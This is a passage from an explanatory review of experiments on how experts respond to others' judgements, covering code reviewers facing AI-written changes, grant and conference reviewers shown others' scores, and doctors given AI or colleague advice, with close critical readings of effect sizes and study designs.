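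Field data don't show that reviewers generally prefer women's code. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* covers 1,010 projects in 14 datasets. Acceptance differed significantly by gender in 13 of the datasets, seven favouring men and six favouring women. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that the amount of pushback authors received at Google varied with all four characteristics. They estimate that the excess pushback takes up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours a day. These studies cover far more real decisions than Huang and colleagues' experiment, but they compare authors who wrote different code.

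### A comment from an earlier reviewer

Spadini and colleagues tested whether an existing comment changes which bugs the next reviewer finds. They worried that a comment about one type of bug would make reviewers look for more of that type and overlook everything else. Their 85 participants, most of them working programmers, each reviewed one of two short Java programs. Each program contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment that correctly pointed out one of the two matching bugs, and the rest saw no comment.

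One type of bug was a missing check for "null", Java's marker for an absent value, which can crash a program. The other made the program return a wrong answer in an unusual case. In the first program, the values not checked for null came from outside the function. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume whoever calls the function has already checked.

| Existing comment | Bug left to find | Found with the comment | Found without it |
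|---|---|---|---|
| Missing null check | Another missing null check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Missing null check | Wrong answer | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Wrong answer | Another wrong answer | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Wrong answer | Missing null check | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. The share of people who found the second null bug was about five times as high with the comment as without it. Spadini and colleagues say the comment made people 12 times more likely to find the bug, but 12 is the odds ratio. Its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 68, so the comment almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

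Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise forget, and don't distract them. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. In the second row, the share of reviewers who found the other bug was 16 points lower with the comment, and by a rough calculation the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 43 points to a rise of about 11. The researchers argue that a larger sample would at most have revealed a trivial effect, but few teams would consider a real 16-point drop trivial if the bugs were serious.

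Even if that fall was real, the comment did more good than harm. Reviewers of the first program found an average of 1.29 of the two remaining bugs with the comment and 0.94 without it. For the second program, the averages were 1.05 and 0.96. Unlike a notice that most colleagues approve, this comment showed reviewers what to look for, and they used it to find more bugs.

The result may not extend to other kinds of comment. The comment in this experiment was always right, and the researchers had asked everyone to find as many bugs as possible. They counted the bugs people found and did not ask anyone to approve or reject the code. A colleague's "looks good to me" does not point to a bug and might lead the next reviewer to read less.

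An observational study by Thongtanunam and Hassan, as summarised by Spadini and colleagues, examined tens of thousands of changes in two open-source projects. Reviewers were more likely to vote for a change if they had often worked with its author. The share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers was associated with how prone to defects the change was, though other factors mattered more. Votes alone can't show whether reviewers who agreed had copied each other, as in a cascade, or had independently noticed the same thing.

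A project could hide comments until each reviewer has finished, as some scientific journals and conferences do. Spadini and colleagues don't think their data justify this. Reviewers would report the same bugs several times and learn less from one another. Hiding only the votes, which their experiment didn't test, would remove the cue that is easiest to copy and keep the specific comments, which are more useful.

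### When an AI wrote the change

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents said how likely they were to accept various changes without asking for more explanation, assuming the automated tests passed, first for a human author and then for an AI. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely", and the shares who rated the AI's change lower or higher than the human's.

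| Type of change | Human author | AI author | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| New tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Restructuring that keeps behaviour the same | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
| Tasks that run at the same time | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |

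The gap is largest for restructuring. A reviewer who accepts a restructuring change without explanation is relying on the author's claim that the program still behaves as before, which the tests may not fully check. The gap is small for security-sensitive code because hardly anyone would accept an unexplained change to it, whoever wrote the change.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the label. The question about AI always came second, which invites people to contrast their answers. Only that question asked about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits. The respondents were also volunteers, and people annoyed by AI-written code may have been more eager to reply.

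Respondents saw the label without any code, so they had to imagine a typical AI-written change. Extra suspicion is sensible if AI-written changes contain more hidden faults, even though the label can't show where a fault is. Otherwise, it leads to false rejections and wasted questions. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's judgement was right, so we can't tell from it which is the case.

Most respondents did not say they refused AI-written changes outright. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria to every author. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description (64.9%), followed by missing tests and large changes that the author had not split up (51.0% each).

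Several of these conditions concern presentation, which an AI can improve without improving the code. Rahman and colleagues point out that a polished description used to show the author's effort, but AI has made such descriptions easy to produce. They found that reviewers put more weight on what a newcomer does during the review, such as responding to failed tests, than on the newcomer's profile. This seems reasonable, since someone who can answer questions about a change has probably read it.

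The label also changed how respondents treated authors. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about communication, 28% described a shift from teaching towards brisker, checklist-like review. One wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt." This may save time if the author is an agent, but a newcomer whose reviewer wrongly suspects her of using AI would miss out on the teaching.

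### What records of real reviews can show

Records of real reviews show how people handled AI-written changes, but they can't separate the effect of the AI label from differences in the code itself. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-written code, or it may have needed more correction. An extra round also takes little time when an agent replies within minutes, so more rounds need not mean more hours of human work.

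Another study they cite, by Afroz and colleagues, followed 294 repositories. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% below what the researchers estimated it would have been without the influx of AI-generated contributions. Maintainers may have become warier of strangers in general, in which case people who wrote their own code had more trouble getting it merged because others used AI. One-time contributions may also have become worse. The 18% figure depends on how well the researchers modelled what would have happened without the influx.

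The rising approval of agents' pull requests in *Habituation at the Gate* need not contradict the suspicion in the survey. Reviewers can distrust AI-written code in principle and still approve more of it as they get used to it, and the agents may have improved in the meantime.

Some projects now require authors to say when they have used AI. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects; 51% of those policies required disclosure. Disclosure lets reviewers adjust how suspicious they are, but it makes the effect of an AI label on reviewers harder to measure, because authors who follow the rule probably differ from those who don't. A cleaner test would randomly add or remove the label on identical changes, some with planted bugs, and count both false approvals and false rejections.

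### When an AI comments first

An AI can also review the code before a person does. In the survey, 18 of the 200 respondents who described new habits used AI to check or sort changes. One team ran a model first so that people could concentrate on design. Rahman and colleagues also cite Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-written pull requests get no review and that automated agents do much of the reviewing for the rest.

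If people respond to an AI's comments as Spadini's participants responded to a colleague's, a correct comment about an easily forgotten bug should help them find others. There is some reason to expect this, because in the film-review experiment described earlier, labelling a second opinion as an AI's rather than a worker's made no significant difference. But an AI reviewer also makes false claims, which people have to spend time checking. People may also take the absence of an AI comment on a line as approval, which they are less likely to do when a colleague has left a single comment.

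A model that reviews code it wrote may also miss its own errors, so human review may be most needed on the lines where the model makes no comment. A team could measure the effect of the AI's comments by planting bugs that its AI reviewer misses and comparing how often people find them with and without the comments visible.

Besides catching errors, code review gives people knowledge and shared ownership of the code. Gullstrand Heander (2025) warns that teams could lose both if they automate it. Reviewers who know less of the code would also be less able to judge whether a confident comment is right.

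### General skill and knowledge of the code

Expertise in code review can mean general skill at programming and reviewing, or knowledge of the program under review. The two often go together, but a programmer with twenty years' experience may know nothing about the module she is reviewing.

Experience made little visible difference to how reviewers responded to these cues. Rahman and colleagues found almost no correlation between years of reviewing and the extra reluctance to accept AI-written changes (0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.17). In Ford and colleagues' data, the more and the less experienced students both spent a median of 7.5% of their viewing time on social signals, but there were only 20 students, and they rated their own experience. Spadini and colleagues adjusted their results for experience but did not test whether experience weakened the effect of the earlier comment.

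Huang and colleagues cite one study suggesting that experts are more sensitive to a machine label, not less. Ryan and colleagues found that inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept automated repairs. The study concerned older repair tools, and the experts may have known the tools' weaknesses.

None of these studies tested whether reviewers who know the code are less influenced by the author's identity or earlier comments. Spadini and colleagues deliberately chose programs that no participant had seen, while Ford and colleagues first taught everyone the rules of tic-tac-toe. The survey offers only a hint, as 46.4% of respondents said they were more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change to unfamiliar code if it came without context or a rationale. A reviewer who maintains the code could supply much of that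 context herself, so she would have less need to judge the change by its author or others' comments.

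## Grant and paper reviewers who see other reviewers' scores

Many funders and conferences let reviewers see what other reviewers thought before they settle on a final score. These reviewers are scientists who work in the field they are judging, whereas the programmers in the code-review experiments judged code they had never seen before. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, points out that researchers have done little causal work on peer review. The few experiments that exist show how far other reviewers' scores move experts, who might be expected to hold to their own opinions.

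### Scores from invented colleagues

*Social Influence among Experts* (Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition for ideas on using computing to help solve health problems. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools, about three quarters of them at Harvard, to review 47 short proposals. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best), without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

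Most reviewers then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers but that the researchers had made up. The range was always entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. The researchers chose the direction at random for reviewers who had given a score from 3 to 6. Reviewers who had given a 1 or 2 always saw higher scores, and those who had given a 7 or 8 always saw lower ones. Everyone could then revise their scores, but the awards depended only on the original ones.

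Reviewers revised their score in 47% of the reviews. In a control group of 30 reviews, where they saw only their own score again, nobody changed their score. About 87% of the revisions were by a single point, and all but one went towards the other scores. On average, reviewers moved about half a point, while the middle of the range they saw was 2.75 points from their own score. They therefore gave the other scores roughly a fifth of the weight.

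The supposed discipline of the other reviewers made almost no difference. Reviewers revised their scores 46.5% of the time when the other scores were attributed to scientists in a similar area and 47.2% when they were attributed to data scientists. The reviewers may have ignored the label or thought both kinds of expertise were relevant to a proposal about computing and health.

Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men after adjustment for rank, confidence and other characteristics, and the gap was larger in fields with few women. The most cited tenth of reviewers revised their scores about 27 points less often than the less cited half. Both estimates are imprecise. The second is based on about 29 people and has a 95% interval of 8 to 45 points.

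Only the competition's staff could see who had revised, so reviewers had little reason to revise for the sake of appearances. They were probably influenced mostly by the information in the other reviewers' scores.

### Do low scores carry more weight than high ones?

Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 lowered their score 64% of the time, while those who had given a 1 or 2 raised theirs only 24% of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that reviewers mind being too lenient more than being too harsh. But extreme scores were not randomly assigned, and there may be a simpler explanation. A reviewer who gives a 1 has often found a specific flaw, which is still there even if others liked the proposal. A reviewer who gives an 8 may just have found nothing wrong, and low scores from others suggest that somebody else did. Among the middle scores, where the direction was random, reviewers revised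 about equally often in both directions (50% and 48%).

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first has the same call for proposals, dates and number of reviewers as the competition above, so only the second adds new evidence. In the second, 92 reviewers used a 1–9 scale to score 50 proposals on the microbes that live in the human body, which were competing for five awards of up to $50,000. Reviewers then saw invented scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, regardless of the scores they had given, so some saw scores that agreed with their own.

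The table combines the two experiments and gives the average change in points, compared with reviewers who saw scores that agreed with theirs.

| Reviews compared | Change after lower scores | Change after higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 |
| Middle scores only | −0.63 | +0.56 |
| Middle scores, same original score | −0.66 | +0.50 |
| Middle scores, same reviewer | −0.91 | +0.51 |

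Lane and colleagues conclude that experts have a negativity bias, meaning that criticism influences them more than praise does. The first row strongly supports this, but it includes the extreme scores that could move in only one direction. The other rows make fairer comparisons, and their gaps are all in the same direction. However, none of these three gaps is statistically significant, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. A modest negativity bias is likely, but the evidence for a large one comes mostly from reviewers who had given very high or very low scores.

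In the second experiment, reviewers also explained why they had or hadn't changed their score. When the other reviewers' scores were lower than their own, 85% of the comments concerned the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% when the others' scores were higher and 62% when they agreed. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw scores of 1–3, lowered the score to 3 and wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a factor that could distort their results. Reviewers who saw higher or matching scores more often simply wrote that they stood by their judgement or that it matched the others'.

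Lane and colleagues take this to mean that low scores made people look harder for weaknesses. If so, the reviewers could find weaknesses in almost any proposal, because the low scores were invented and unrelated to the proposal's quality. The weaknesses may still have been real, since few three-page proposals have none. Reviewers may also have lowered the score first and then looked for a reason to justify it.

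To estimate the effect on funding, Lane and colleagues selected the 160 reviews in which the invented range contained the real average of the other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered 40 of these scores, raised 14 and left 106 unchanged. Under the revised scores, four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second would have lost their awards. This probably overstates the real turnover, because the selection left only about two reviews per proposal, and a one-point change by one reviewer matters much less in a panel of seven or nine.

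### Who speaks first at a conference

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), three or four reviewers score each paper independently. They then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online under anonymous labels. The chairs make the final decision. If reviewers follow whoever comments first, whether a paper is accepted could depend on which reviewer the chair asks to begin.

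*A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested this at ICML 2020 with 1,544 borderline papers and 2,797 reviewers, who did not know about the experiment. For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers each time to keep the mix of participants the same, so that only the order differed.

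Reviewers often ignored the request, but enough complied that the most favourable reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second. The first group's acceptance rate was slightly lower, 21% compared with 25%, whereas herding should have made it higher. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.104).

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. The requests changed who opened the discussion for fewer than half of the papers, so the effect on those papers could be more than twice as large. Even then, the data are consistent with at most about two extra acceptances per hundred papers when a favourable reviewer speaks first. This is fairly strong evidence that the first speaker's opinion did not shift decisions towards it.

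In earlier experiments on group discussion, the first proposal predicted the group's choice well. In an earlier version of their paper (2020), Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the first speakers in most of those studies had volunteered to go first, and people who volunteer may be more assertive throughout the discussion. When researchers in one of the studies picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence.

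### Why the experiments gave different answers

The grant reviewers changed their scores after seeing other people's, while the ICML study found no herding. These results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. The grant experiments compared reviewers who saw other people's scores with reviewers who saw only their own, or reviewers shown high scores with reviewers shown low ones. At ICML, everyone saw every review, and only the speaking order varied.

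The ICML reviewers did influence each other. The standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth in both groups. Reviewers who opened a discussion moved towards the average of the initial scores, by 0.10 points if the organisers had asked for a reviewer who favoured the paper to open and by 0.20 if they had asked for one who didn't. Other reviewers moved in the opposite direction, and the average score hardly changed.

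The kind of disagreement also differed. Grant reviewers saw a range of scores that lay entirely above or entirely below their own. Stelmakh and colleagues chose papers with at least one score on each side of the borderline, so most reviewers had an ally, and having an ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. ICML reviewers could also read the reasons behind a score and had already written a full review of their own. A first speaker who only repeats a review that everyone has read adds little information, so the trial doesn't show what would happen in a meeting where the others don't already know the first speaker's opinion.

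### Is revising a mistake?

In Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, Teplitskiy says it is "generally good to take other opinions into account", especially those of serious experts. He and his colleagues support this with a simple model. Suppose that your score and a colleague's are both equal to the proposal's true quality plus some random error. The most accurate combination gives your colleague's score a weight of

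(V₁ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

where V₁ is the variance of your error, V₂ is the variance of your colleague's, and C is their covariance, which is positive if you tend to make the same mistakes. If you are equally reliable, the weight is one half, and you should meet in the middle. If your errors are also independent, this cuts your typical error by about 30%.

The grant reviewers gave the other reviewers' scores a weight of about one fifth when revising their own. If errors are independent, that weight is right only when the others' typical error is twice as large as one's own. This can't be true of most reviewers, so by this standard they revised too little. Women came closer to the ideal weight than men did, and the most cited reviewers were furthest from it. The most cited reviewers' original scores were no closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores than anyone else's were, which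 gives no evidence that they had good reason to trust themselves more.

None of this shows that revising made the scores more accurate. Closeness to the average is a poor measure of accuracy, because the whole panel can be wrong, and nobody knows which of the 47 ideas would have worked. In the experiment, the reviewers who revised were moving towards made-up numbers that they had no reason to suspect, so it measured their openness to influence rather than their judgement.

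Revising can also help each reviewer without helping the panel. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 3, 5 and 7, and each moves halfway towards the average of the other two. Their scores become 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The average is still 5, so the panel has learned nothing, though it now looks nearly unanimous. Stelmakh and colleagues cite several studies in which different panels discussed the same submissions. Discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them, as one would expect if reviewers mostly average their scores.

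If some reviewers revise their scores less than others, the average changes too. When the reviewer who gave the 3 doesn't move, the scores become 3, 5 and 5.5 and the average falls to 4.5. So even if nobody notices anything new about the proposal, a panel will become harsher when its low scorers revise less than its high scorers, and it will drift towards the opinions of famous members when they seldom revise.

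### Judging before seeing other people's views

All these reviewers recorded a score before they saw anyone else's, which keeps information that a panel would otherwise lose. Suppose two members of a three-person panel see the first member's score before forming an opinion, and each gives a score halfway between that one and the one they would have given alone. The first member's opinion then makes up two thirds of the panel's average, and the other two contribute a sixth each. If all three are equally reliable, this average is only as accurate as that of two independent reviewers.

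If reviewers write down their own scores before the discussion, the organiser can still average those scores later. The original scores also show whether three reviewers who end up agreeing each reached that view independently or two of them followed the third. In an informational cascade, nobody can tell these cases apart afterwards.

Reviewers who record a score before seeing other reviewers' scores may cling to it. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, mention frequent complaints that reviewers change their scores too little after authors reply. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing an answer down made people less likely to follow a group that was wrong, but the same commitment would also make them less likely to follow a group that was right. A panel can reduce the problem by asking for a provisional score and saying in advance that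 it expects reviewers to revise it when they learn something.

A panel that reviews AI outputs has a further reason to collect judgements separately. Averaging works well for judging a proposal's overall merit, but a reviewer either notices a dangerous step in an agent's plan or misses it. The next table uses the invented reviewer from earlier, who rejects 60% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and assumes that three such reviewers judge independently.

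| Rule for rejecting an output | Harmful rejected (of 20) | Harmless rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 12 | 49 |
| At least two of three object | 13 | 7 |
| Any of three objects | 19 | 140 |

A majority vote greatly reduces false rejections but catches hardly any more harmful outputs than one reviewer does, because often only one of the three has noticed the fault. Acting on any objection catches nearly all of them. The 140 harmless outputs this also flags are too many to reject outright, but the panel could treat a single objection as a reason to look again. This only works if the reviewer who noticed the fault says so. If she drops her objection after seeing two approvals, the panel has no sign of the fault.

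Each reviewer should therefore record a verdict and any specific faults before seeing the others' verdicts, then discuss the faults with the panel. This would suit plans and large code changes. The gain in practice would be smaller than in the table, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot.

The negativity bias may not carry over to such a panel. The grant reviewers were choosing a few winners from many proposals, so harsh scores were normal and had no downside for them. Developers usually face worse consequences for refusing than for approving, so they may be less willing to follow a colleague who objects.

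### When one of the reviews comes from an AI

Conferences have begun to run experiments with AI in peer review, but neither of the two largest recent ones tested the effect of an AI's verdict. In 2025 the machine-learning conference ICLR gave reviewers a language model's comments on more than 20,000 of their own reviews. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), 27% of the reviewers updated their reviews, which became about 80 words longer and which evaluators judged more informative. The model commented on how people had written their reviews, so the result is only weak evidence about whether its opinion of a paper would have swayed them.

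*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes the other experiment, which took place at ICML 2026. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a stricter policy on using language models and 912 to a more permissive one, then compared reviews of the same papers under the two policies. The comparison can show how permission to use AI changes a person's review, but not how people respond to AI-written reviews.

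Observational data suggest that AI could change the scores a panel sees. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* cites an analysis that found at least 15.8% of reviews at an earlier ICLR were AI-assisted. Their scores were about 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers, and the analysis estimated that AI-assisted reviews raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%.

Reviews written entirely by AI are more generous still. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared them with human reviews of the same papers and found that the gap was largest for weak papers, some of which the AI would have accepted and people would have rejected. An AI score that a panel sees first can strongly influence the panel's scores even if the AI has no vote. If three reviewers each move halfway towards it, the AI score makes up half of their average.

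The AI's review would raise scores most for the papers that most deserve rejection. Grant reviewers seldom raised a very low score once they had given it, so having panel members score a paper before they see the AI's review might protect against this. Reviewers who read the AI's review first may not give such a low score to begin with.

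## Doctors given advice labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague

The grant reviewers scored each proposal before seeing anyone else's opinion, but doctors often see an AI's reading together with the scan, so they may never form their own opinion. Researchers have tested whether doctors trust such advice less when they think it comes from an AI rather than a colleague, and whether experience helps them notice wrong advice.

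### The same advice under two labels

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists, who specialise in reading medical images, and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with suggested findings and a diagnosis, and each doctor saw six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as performing on par with experts in the field, so neither label implied better advice.

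The doctors rated the advice on seven-point scales, then accepted its diagnosis or gave a different one. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever they proposed instead, so the experiment measured approval more than diagnostic accuracy. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with the human label, compared with the AI label | +0.53 | +0.22 (not significant) |
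| Rating of wrong advice, compared with correct advice | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50% | 38% |
| Correct advice rejected | 10% | 25% |
| d' | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Radiologists gave the advice lower ratings when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label had no significant effect on their diagnoses or on those of the other doctors. By a rough calculation, the label could still have changed the odds of a correct answer by a factor of up to about two in either group. Its effect on ratings was significant among radiologists (0.53) and not among the other doctors (0.22), but the difference between those two effects could easily be chance.

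The difference in sensitivity is much clearer. Radiologists were better at choosing which advice to accept, although they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. They accepted about 80% of all the advice, and the less specialised doctors accepted about 72%. Gaube and colleagues write that the less specialised doctors had a stronger tendency to agree with advice, but this is true only of wrong advice.

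Studies of other groups also suggest that labels affect opinions more than actions. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a survey experiment, telling people whether advice came from a nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT affected how credible they found it more than whether they thought someone should follow it. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), mental health clinicians gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written, though they could not tell which advice experts had written. They may have guessed that the advice they liked came from an expert. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels themselves.

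However, Dr. Johnson was a stranger, and nobody in the experiment had to explain a disagreement to him. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a junior doctor would treat advice from her own supervisor.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Automation bias is the usual medical term for over-reliance on automated advice. The 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

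The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment. The last column compares each group's loss with the inexperienced readers' loss.

| Experience | Readers | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion | Loss | Share of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
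| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points | |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points | 6% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points | 39% |

The most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, avoided about 23 points of the loss but still suffered the other 37, or 61% of it. The group had only five people, so their accuracy after wrong suggestions could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 57%, but even 57% is far below 82%.

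All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. A hospital that checked its readers only on cases the AI got right would therefore see no benefit from experience.

The losses combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones, because every reader had a suggestion for every mammogram. If the inexperienced readers would have got 50% right on their own, harm and help would each account for about half of their 60-point loss. The AI was also simulated, and the review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. Readers might become suspicious when suggestions are wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and rarer errors could be easier to miss.

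### Newer trials

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read the same scans with and without a commercial AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm.

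Without the AI, readers at all three experience levels were certain in 60% to 63% of readings that the places the AI wrongly marked were normal. With it, this share fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones, though the second fall was not significant. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. This may be because a senior doctor can recognise a harmless loop in an artery that the AI has marked, while a junior doctor who sees nothing unusual there cannot explain the mark.

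The AI also helped the inexperienced readers most, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) similarly notes that the gains and the risks are concentrated among junior doctors. Withholding the AI from inexperienced readers would prevent some false alarms but leave more aneurysms undetected.

Two of the nine radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI's finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. This is normative influence, and knowing more about aneurysms doesn't remove it. Each experience group had only three radiologists, so the study can't show whether senior doctors feel this pressure less.

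The difference between experience levels was even larger in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a cancer risk estimate from a language model. Half of the trainees were in their first three years. The others were in their fourth or fifth and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The junior trainees chose the correct next step 77% of the time when the estimate was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. The advanced trainees' accuracy hardly changed, at 91% with right estimates and 89% with wrong ones.

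Experience prevented about 96% of the loss in this study, compared with 39% in the mammography experiment. Much of the difference is probably due to this study's use of written cases. The text already described what the images showed, so a trainee who knew the rules had most of what she needed to reject a bad estimate. The wrong estimates were also easy to doubt because they differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points.

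Other recent trials show that language models can mislead qualified doctors, but their main results combine people with different amounts of experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points per case. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which may have reduced the effect but did not prevent it.

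*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, in which half of the cases again contained planted errors. Some doctors saw only ChatGPT's answer. Others also saw its accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its answer to that case. Doctors who saw the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Only the traffic light varied with the case, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure.

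Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), the researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's help, so those doctors were probably not just copying its assessments. But the researchers did not plant errors to test whether doctors would catch them, and similar notes could also mean that some doctors ignored the chatbot.

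The recent studies of aneurysms and written breast cases therefore show the gradient with experience, but they involved only 29 doctors in total. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) tested 42 doctors, excluding juniors, and found no significant difference by seniority in the benefit of a language model, though it may have been too small to detect one.

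### Skill, seniority and confidence

"Expert" can mean someone who is good at the task, someone with long experience or high rank, or someone confident in her own judgement. These qualities often go together, but they lead to different predictions about how people respond to advice.

A skilled doctor has evidence of her own to compare with the AI's. Suppose she and an AI give different answers to a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If she is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, the chance that she is the one who is right is

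p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time. A doctor who is right 95% of the time will be right in 77% of her disagreements with it, so she should usually keep her answer. A doctor who is right 70% of the time will be right in only 29% of hers, so she should usually accept the AI's answer. If she believes she is as accurate as the first doctor, she will keep her own answer and be wrong in 71% of the disagreements.

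*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, reports how many times radiologists and an AI were each right when they disagreed about a mammogram.

| | Disagreements | Doctor right, overall | Doctor right when only the AI suspected cancer | Doctor right when only the doctor suspected cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 319 | 45% | 33% | 80% |
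| Senior residents | 380 | 37% | 28% | 72% |
| Junior residents | 838 | 33% | 27% | 63% |

More experienced doctors were right more often when they disagreed with the AI, but even consultants were wrong in more than half of their disagreements. The kind of disagreement mattered more than the doctor's rank. Doctors at every level were usually right when they suspected cancer and the AI did not, and usually wrong when they dismissed an AI warning. These results depend on how many of the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, a much larger share of the AI's warnings would be false.

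Seniority should help doctors resist wrong advice only if it has made them better at the particular task. The advanced trainees in the written cases had far fewer years of experience than the most experienced mammogram readers, but they resisted wrong advice better. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the trainees' rotation in breast imaging may have helped more than extra years in another branch of radiology would have. Rank can also give doctors other reasons to accept or refuse advice, such as responsibility for the outcome or a reputation to protect.

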